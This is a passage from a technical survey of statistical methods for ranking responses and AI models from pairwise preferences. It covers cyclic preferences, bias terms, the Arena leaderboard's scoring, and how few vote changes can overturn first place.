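In TASTE, no designer's own choices contained a cycle, though the procedure may have encouraged this, since designers continued until their ranking was settled. The majority votes of five designers formed a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% expected from random rankings. The rate was significantly below 21% for four of the nine criteria. Zhu and colleagues infer that the designers share a weak common order, with individual noise on top, and aren't split into factions. These rates are evidence against a split into three or more camps like Condorcet's, but they can't rule out two camps, because the larger camp's order would win every majority vote and produce no cycles.

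Some judgments may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. In two datasets they analyzed, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. The researchers recommend repeating questions in later sessions and varying their wording and order.

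These repeats can help identify the cause of a particular cycle. More votes and the significance tests described earlier can show whether it is noise. A cycle that persists in the pooled data but not in any single judge's votes reflects disagreement between people, and removing it would discard some of their views. A cycle that one judge repeats across sessions may mean the judge uses different criteria for different pairs.

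### Reward models with a cyclic part

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep cycles in the reward model. They give each response an ordinary score r_i and an embedding v_i of length 1, and set the log-odds for i over j to

r_i − r_j + v_iᵀ W v_j,

where swapping i and j reverses the sign of the last term. In the simplest case the embeddings are points on a circle, and the last term is proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then beat each other in a cycle, while a high score r can still put a fourth response above them all.

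On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can pick the right response out of four, this model scored 57.6% with a small base model and 71.0% with a larger one. The best alternatives scored 56.4% and 70.1%. These gains don't show that human preferences are cyclic, because the benchmark has correct answers. They are also not much larger than the effect of a minor design change, since removing one constraint from a version of the larger model raised its score by 0.6 points. The clearest test of cycles used artificial ones built from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for each criterion.

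Unlike in HodgeRank, the two parts are not guaranteed to be perpendicular. The theory requires the embeddings to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may include some of the ordinary ranking.

### A shared taste for length

Residuals can't reveal a bias that all judges share if it changes each response's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the response it is compared with. A preference for longer responses has this effect when it raises the log-odds of choosing response i over response j in proportion to the difference in their lengths. HodgeRank on log-odds margins then leaves the same residuals however strong the preference is.

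Adding a length term to the fit doesn't help within one prompt, because any length effect can be offset by changing the responses' scores. It can help when the items being ranked are models, since a model's responses vary in length from prompt to prompt. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds terms to the BTL model for length, for the position of each response and for a judge's affinity for particular models, including itself. But longer answers may be better, so someone still has to decide how much of the length effect is bias.

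Position bias is easier to check for, by showing each pair in both orders. Zhu and colleagues did this with six models that judge images, and between 44% and 87% of verdicts favored the same position after the images were swapped.

### Does auditing improve the trained model?

Yeh and Li provide the broadest evidence on cleaning preference data. They tested 13 methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, none of which uses HodgeRank or Rank Centrality. They trained Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset by direct preference optimisation and scored its responses with a separate reward model.

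The best method takes six existing reward models and removes a record if most of them prefer the rejected response. It was the only one of the 13 to raise the average score on all four datasets. With four other base models, it raised the score in 11 of 16 cases. Reversing the flagged labels instead of removing the records did worse on every dataset, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it scored 3.2, compared with 6.3 without cleaning. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged records in HelpSteer2, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Reversing the label can't fix a poor prompt, so it makes sense to read flagged records before relabelling them.

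Cleaning can improve a trained model, but there is little evidence that HodgeRank residuals are a good way to choose what to clean. In the closest test, the experiment with TCR, HodgeRank did about as well as TCR and not clearly better than counting wins. A direct test would take a dataset with several responses per prompt and train one model on all of it, one without the pairs with the largest residuals, and one without the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

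## How well do these methods rank AI models?

Almost any ranking method has enough data to rank AI models on a public leaderboard, because each model has thousands of judgments, whereas a response in a preference dataset may have only one. The order therefore depends less on the method than on how the analyst counts ties, which opponents each model faced, and how close the leading models are.

### How the main public arena computes its scores

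Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) is the main public ranking of AI models by human votes on pairs of answers. It calls these pairings battles. The site fits BTL scores by maximum likelihood, using open-source code described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. The calculation has four main steps, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

1. Filter the votes. Capping the number of votes on heavily repeated prompts removes about 10% of them. Other filters remove conversations in which the user tried to find out a model's identity, and users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.
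2. Weight each battle in inverse proportion to how often it appears, so that older models with many votes don't dominate the fit.
3. Maximise the weighted likelihood, with extra terms for known biases.
4. Calculate confidence intervals from a formula based on the normal approximation. Until July 2025, the site instead refitted the scores on many random resamples of the votes, which gave nearly the same intervals but took far more computation.

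The extra terms in step 3 work like ordinary regression coefficients. Since March 2026, the site has turned 10% of its one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began counting those votes. Arena noticed that they favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same organisation as the earlier turns of the conversation. In outline, the fit became

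log-odds that the left answer wins = θ_left − θ_right + β₁d + β₂s,

where d marks a battle of this kind and s records which model, if either, shares an organisation with the earlier turns. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ absorb the two biases, so they no longer distort the scores. The arena's style-controlled leaderboards use the same approach for features of the answers' style. Its newer leaderboard for agents relies on behavioural signals such as retries and user disapproval, not on preference votes alone.

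When preferences have a cyclic part, the scores depend on the mix of opponents, and reweighting can correct that mix only for pairs of models that have met. If the site retired one model before another arrived, the two have no battles to reweight. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* therefore claims too much when it says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the company samples the models. The mix also changes over time, because the site may sample some models more often than others. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of the policy, gave new and leading models as examples.

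### From intervals to ranks

LMArena published its code with an example that fits a basic BTL model to votes released in July 2025. The last column below applies a ranking rule the arena has used, in which a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118 to 1131 | 1 |
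| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1098 | 1082 to 1114 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078 to 1108 | 2 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073 to 1086 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o, March version | 1078 | 1071 to 1085 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May preview | 1075 | 1065 to 1085 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1, May version | 1074 | 1067 to 1082 | 3 |
| Grok 3 preview | 1071 | 1064 to 1079 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental | 1067 | 1059 to 1075 | 4 |
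| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1061 | 1055 to 1067 | 6 |

Five models share second place, which reflects the uncertainty better than listing them from second to sixth. But a small difference can still change a model's rank under this rule. DeepSeek R1 is third instead of second because the top of its interval is 0.2 points below the bottom of the March preview's.

Two models can also differ significantly when their intervals overlap. The March preview's interval overlaps o3's, but its lead is 18.5 points, with a standard error of about 8.8 if the two models' errors are independent. The lead is therefore 2.1 standard errors, enough to pass the usual 5% test. For two models with equal standard errors, the intervals separate only when the lead is about 2.8 standard errors of the difference. An interval for the difference is a better guide to whether one model beats another.

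### Why maximum likelihood is the default

Maximum likelihood is fast enough to rank a few hundred models. Arena-Rank and the code it replaced both use maximum likelihood, but Arena-Rank is more than 30 times faster, partly because it doesn't refit the scores on resampled votes.

Maximum likelihood also has the lowest variance under BTL. The arena lists a model only after the model has received at least 1,000 votes. If P(1 − P) averages 0.2 per vote, where P is the probability that one model beats the other, 1,000 votes give a standard error of about 0.07 in the log-score.

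The ability to add terms probably matters most in practice. Accounting for a new bias takes only one more coefficient, and the intervals then include the uncertainty in it. HodgeRank is also a regression, so it can take extra terms, but computing log-odds margins requires several votes with the same values of those terms. Extra terms are harder to add to Rank Centrality's random walk.

### Seventy-two methods on mathematics problems

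*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, published in March 2026, is the broadest comparison of methods on AI models. It uses right and wrong answers instead of votes. The paper tested 20 reasoning models on four olympiad-style mathematics benchmarks with 30 questions each, and every model answered every question 80 times. To use pairwise methods, it treated each attempt at a question as a contest between two models. A model won if it was right and its opponent was wrong, and otherwise the two tied. This made 2,400 contests per pair on each benchmark.

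The reference was the order by average accuracy. The table shows which methods reproduced it exactly from all 80 attempts.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BrUMO 2025 | All four pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality, ties as half a win | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rank Centrality, ties ignored | no | no | no | no | no |
| HodgeRank, win margins | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
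| HodgeRank, log-odds margins | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Maximum likelihood, ties modelled | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximum likelihood, ties ignored | no | no | yes | no | no |
| SerialRank | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The "yes" results throughout the rows for HodgeRank and Rank Centrality follow from algebra, so they aren't strong support for those methods. Let a_i be model i's accuracy. Model i's wins against j minus its losses to j equal i's right answers minus j's, so the margin of i over j is a_i − a_j. HodgeRank's scores are therefore the accuracies shifted to sum to zero, the gradient share is always 100%, and turning right and wrong answers into contests this way can't produce a cycle.

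For Rank Centrality, the same margins mean that i's share of wins against j is (1 + a_i − a_j)/2. Putting this into the walk's balance equations gives i's long-run share of time as

(1 + a_i − A) / [n(1 + ā − a_i)],

where ā is the plain average accuracy and A is the average weighted by the shares themselves. A higher accuracy raises the numerator and lowers the denominator, so Rank Centrality always ranks these models by accuracy. The benchmark can't show whether either method would do well on votes that contain cycles.

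The treatment of ties can change the ranking. In the researchers' example, model X answers six of eight questions correctly, Y five and Z two. Without the ties, X beats Y 3 to 2, X beats Z 6 to 2, and Y beats Z 3 to 0. Maximum likelihood then puts Y first because Y never lost to Z, with scores for Y, X and Z in the ratio 4.60 to 4.47 to 1. Repeating the eight questions any number of times gives the same result, so more data won't make this ranking match the one by correct answers. If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, maximum likelihood puts X first.

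On average, the methods' rankings agreed closely with the accuracy order, with a mean Kendall's τ between 0.93 and 0.95 on the four benchmarks. The outliers were mostly voting rules and methods that give more weight to harder questions. Minimax, a voting rule, fell to 0.68 on one benchmark.

### One attempt per question

With only one attempt per question, no method can reliably recover the full order. On the 120 pooled questions, Rank Centrality, average accuracy and Borda counting were among the 21 methods that tied for the best average τ, 0.865. A τ of 0.865 means that about 13 of the 190 pairs of models are in the wrong order. HodgeRank scored 0.862 with win margins and 0.860 with log-odds. Its win-margin scores are just shifted accuracies, so the difference between 0.862 and 0.865 probably comes from rounding errors that break exact ties.

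On a single benchmark of 30 questions, the best average τ was between 0.78 and 0.86. The same method was best on three of the four benchmarks. It adds information from one extra run in which each model always picks its most probable next word. This information made the ranking steadier, but it can also make the order less accurate, and on the pooled questions it lowered τ to 0.786.

Consistent rankings aren't necessarily accurate. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, came closest to its own 80-attempt ranking on the pooled questions (τ = 0.892), but its agreement with the accuracy order was only 0.807.

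These results apply to dense data, where every pair of models is compared equally often. An arena's comparison graph is sparser and less even, and its voters have different tastes, so the choice of method could matter more there.

### LLM judges and the choice of opponent

Many automatic evaluations save money by using a star design, in which an LLM judge compares each model only with one fixed baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (ICML 2025) shows that the resulting ranking can change with the baseline because the judges' preferences are not transitive.

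Suppose model A beats baseline G 60% of the time and model B beats it 55% of the time. Against another baseline, H, A wins 50% and B wins 58%. So A ranks first when the baseline is G but second when it is H. With only one baseline, the comparisons contain no loops, so HodgeRank would report a gradient share of 100% and could not detect the disagreement. With both baselines, the comparisons form a loop from A to G to B to H and back to A. The raw margins (win rate minus loss rate) put A ahead of B by 0.10 through G and behind by 0.16 through H. This discrepancy of 0.26 would show up as a cyclic remainder.

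The ICML paper's remedy is a round robin among all the models, followed by a BTL fit. This raised Kendall's τ with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.821 to 0.863. The intransitivity remains, but each model's score now averages over the same opponents instead of depending on one.

A round robin of 50 models needs 1,225 pairs, compared with 49 for a single baseline. The paper therefore also proposes a Swiss-style tournament, which matches models with similar current scores. Using two or three baselines also takes fewer pairs than a round robin. Even two can show whether the order depends on the opponent, and with 50 models they need only 97 pairs, including the one between the baselines.

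A model's results can depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the opponent. Rewording prompts without changing their meaning can help interpret HodgeRank's remainders. If a pair's remainder changes sign, it is probably noise, but if it keeps its sign across many rewordings, it is more likely to reflect something stable about how the judge compares those two models.

### Several judges and cyclic verdicts

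Judges also differ in how sharply they distinguish good answers from bad ones, and pooling their votes can put models in the wrong order. Suppose model A's true log-score is 0.5 above a baseline's and model B's is 1.0 above it. A sharp judge doubles every difference and compares A with the baseline, while a dull judge halves every difference and compares B with the baseline. The observed log-odds of beating the baseline are 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, so a pooled fit wrongly ranks A first.

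The judge-aware model of January 2026, described in the previous section, corrects this by estimating each judge's sensitivity along with the scores. This works only if the judges' comparisons overlap enough to distinguish a sensitive judge from a large difference in quality. In the example, each judge saw one pair, so no method could tell the two explanations apart.

Another approach is to find the order that best fits the verdicts, even though they contain cycles. Exact aggregation finds the best order by a chosen criterion, while faster methods only approximate it. The exact order never does worse than Borda counting by that criterion, but it isn't guaranteed to be closer to the models' true quality.

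For 20 models, a program can find the order that Kemeny's rule picks by building it from the best orders of smaller groups, of which there are about a million. This method is impossible for 300 models. An exact order also comes without scores or error bars.

### How few votes can change first place?

The top spot on a public leaderboard gets the most attention, and it can depend on a handful of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Testing every set would take too long, so they fitted the BTL scores once, estimated how much each vote affected the difference between two models' scores, and removed the most influential votes. They then refitted the scores to confirm that the order had changed. Oyarhoseini and colleagues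 used a similar search in May 2026, and also tried reversing votes instead of removing them.

| Votes | Total | Removals needed, Huang | Removals needed, Oyarhoseini | Reversals needed, Oyarhoseini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,800 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
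| MT-bench, human | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

All these numbers are upper limits, because a better search might find a smaller set. The tenfold disagreement on WebDev Arena shows how much the numbers can depend on the search and on details such as the treatment of ties.

The two decisive votes in the human Chatbot Arena data were both losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, one to the 43rd-ranked model and one to the 45th. Removing these two votes moved it ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. An LLM that reviewed them labeled them atypical, but that doesn't justify deleting them. Under BTL, a strong model sometimes loses to a weak one, so removing only the losses that look wrong would inflate its score.

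The full ranking is much more stable than first place. In the same data, the 30 reversals chosen to do the most damage lowered Kendall's τ with the original ranking only to about 0.985, so about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Thirty random changes had almost no effect.

### Near-ties explain most of the fragility

The human Chatbot Arena dataset has 64 models, with an average of about 1,800 votes per model. If each vote adds 0.2 to the sum of P(1 − P), the total for a typical model is about 360. Reversing one vote moves that model's log-score by about 1/360, or 0.003, and removing a very surprising loss moves the score by nearly as much. Two removals can therefore close a gap of at most about 0.006. The standard error of the difference between two such models is √(2/360), or 0.075, so the top two were less than a tenth of a standard error apart.

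A different experiment supports the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes 100 times, and the top model stayed first in 77 of the trials. Removing 1% of votes at random typically moves the score difference between two models by a tenth of its standard error, so a model that stays ahead 77% of the time has an original lead of about 0.07 standard errors. Without other information, a lead that small means the probability that the top model is better than the runner-up is about 53%.

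The MT-bench ranking was far more stable. Its human data cover only six models, with about 1,100 votes each, and changing the leader took 46 reversals. By the same calculation, GPT-4's lead over Claude was between two and four standard errors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the ranking was more stable because MT-bench used expert annotators and carefully designed questions. Both may have helped, but the larger lead is enough to explain the stability.

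Reversing a small share of the votes can overturn a clear lead, not just a near-tie. For two typical models in the Chatbot Arena data, overturning a lead of two standard errors would take about 54 reversals, or under 0.1% of all votes, if none were votes between those two models. If the lead stays at two standard errors as the data grow, the number of reversals needed grows only as the square root of the number of votes, so the percentage falls. A tiny percentage is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a bad leaderboard.

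Rankings are harder to upset when a change requires clear evidence. When Huang and colleagues used ranks based on confidence intervals, changing the set of models in first place took 29 removals instead of two. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked of two neighbours had to move far enough ahead that its interval lay entirely above the other's. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as swapping their scores. That average comes from places below first, such as 22nd for the human Chatbot Arena votes. For reversals, the ratio ranged from about 5 on MT-bench to 25 on basketball results.

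Huang and colleagues argue that worst-case removal is still worth testing alongside confidence intervals. The intervals assume that votes are independent draws from one population, but the same people may vote many times and choose similar prompts. The argument is fair, because a lead that disappears when two votes are removed isn't trustworthy under any assumption. Surviving hundreds of reversals also gives a lead some protection against errors the intervals don't account for.

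Some of those errors are deliberate. Huang and colleagues cite work in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. They also cite a study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

### Removing a model, or changing the method

Deleting all of one model's votes can change a ranking more than reversing a few votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the human Chatbot Arena data, whose votes made up 6.2% of the total, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten positions. They present this as a risk of retiring models from a leaderboard. Arena avoids much of this risk by keeping a model's past battles in the fit after removing the model from the leaderboard.

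All these tests used maximum likelihood, so they don't show whether spectral scores would be steadier. Rank Centrality would give somewhat less weight to the two losses against much weaker models, if those pairs had a typical number of votes. But it gives more weight to results against strong opponents, and a single vote can decide the whole result for a pair that has met only once. Different votes would probably do the most damage, but there might be just as few of them. No method can reliably order two models whose scores differ by less than a tenth of the difference's standard error.

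A fair test would run the same search separately for each method and report the number of changes alongside the top model's lead, measured in standard errors. Otherwise, a method could look stable just because it put a larger gap between the top two models.

### Choosing the next comparison

Adaptive evaluation uses the results so far to choose the next comparison, so it can devote more of its comparisons to models whose order is uncertain. It can choose both the pair of models and the prompt they answer.

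For pairs, the saving comes from two sources. A vote between models i and j carries information P_ij(1 − P_ij), which is 0.25 in an even contest but only 0.05 when one side wins 95% of the time. The position of the pair in the comparison graph matters too. If R is the current variance of θ_i − θ_j and all contests are even, one more vote between i and j lowers the variance by about R²/4. On a well-connected graph, a vote between i and some third model lowers it by only about a quarter as much. A simple adaptive procedure is therefore:

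1. Compare every model with a few others, chosen so that the graph is connected without bottlenecks.
2. Fit the scores and find the decisions that are still uncertain, such as which models belong in the top ten.
3. For each possible pair, calculate how much one more vote would reduce the variance of the score differences behind those decisions.
4. Collect votes on the best pairs, refit and repeat.
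5. Stop when the remaining differences are too small to matter, or when the budget runs out.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested a rule of this kind by adding 12 comparisons to narrow one model's confidence interval. Their rule narrowed it by 0.17% to 0.72%, depending on the dataset, while random pairs narrowed it by at most 0.08%. A rule modelled on Chatbot Arena's own sampling performed slightly worse on average than theirs. They assumed the current favourite won each added comparison and collected no new votes, so the experiment tests how well the rules plan comparisons but not how well they find the true order.

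Step 5 needs a minimum difference worth resolving, because an adaptive method without one could use all its votes on a difference that no user would notice. If the true log-scores of the top two models in the Chatbot Arena data differed by 0.0055, the better model would win 50.14% of their contests. Establishing that lead at two standard errors would take about half a million votes comparing the two directly.

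Choosing prompts can save votes in a similar way. If two models each solve 95% of the questions in a set, independently of each other, only 9.5% of the questions separate them, compared with 50% if each solves half. Arena has a separate leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of its prompts, and reports that these prompts separate the models more sharply.

The choice of prompts can change what the scores measure. If model A is better at mathematics and model B at everyday writing, a method that selects prompts where the models differ may choose mostly mathematics prompts and rank A first. To estimate performance on the original mix, the analyst has to record each prompt's probability of selection and give more weight to prompts that were unlikely to be selected. Reweighting can't correct for prompts that had no chance of selection.

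Stopping an evaluation as soon as two ordinary 95% intervals separate also raises the error rate above 5%, because the intervals are checked many times and could separate by chance at any check. The analyst can instead use intervals designed for repeated checking or test the final order on new votes.

### What to publish beside the scores

The most useful addition to a leaderboard would be a table of wins, losses and ties for every pair of models. For 300 models it would have at most 44,850 rows, and it would contain no prompts or personal data. Anyone could use it to refit the scores by another method, look for bottlenecks or measure cycles. If the fit includes bias terms like Arena's, the table should also split each pair's results by the values of those terms. Arena publishes its code and a fraction of its votes, which is enough to check the method but not to reproduce the current scores.

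A leaderboard should give an interval for each model's rank as well as its score. It should also give the estimated score difference between close competitors, with its own interval, because checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a poor test of whether the models differ. For the top model, it could report the lead in standard errors and the smallest known number of reversed votes that would put another model first.

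A measure of fit would show whether a single ranking is a reasonable summary of the votes. The gradient share can serve this purpose if the leaderboard also reports the share expected by chance and whether it used single votes or pair averages. A list of the pairs with the largest remainders, measured in standard errors, would be more informative because it could show users choosing between two models that the lower-ranked one reliably beats the higher-ranked one.

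The leaderboard should also state how it handles ties, weights battles, filters votes and samples models, and show how the ranking changes under reasonable alternatives. Arena's changelog already records most such changes. Ranking the same votes with the old and new formulas would show whether a model moved because of new votes or a new formula.

Reports of rankings by LLM judges should also include the judges' names and versions, their exact instructions, the opponents each model faced, and the results with each pair of answers shown in both orders. Repeating part of the evaluation with another baseline and a reworded prompt would show how much the ranking depends on the test rather than the models.
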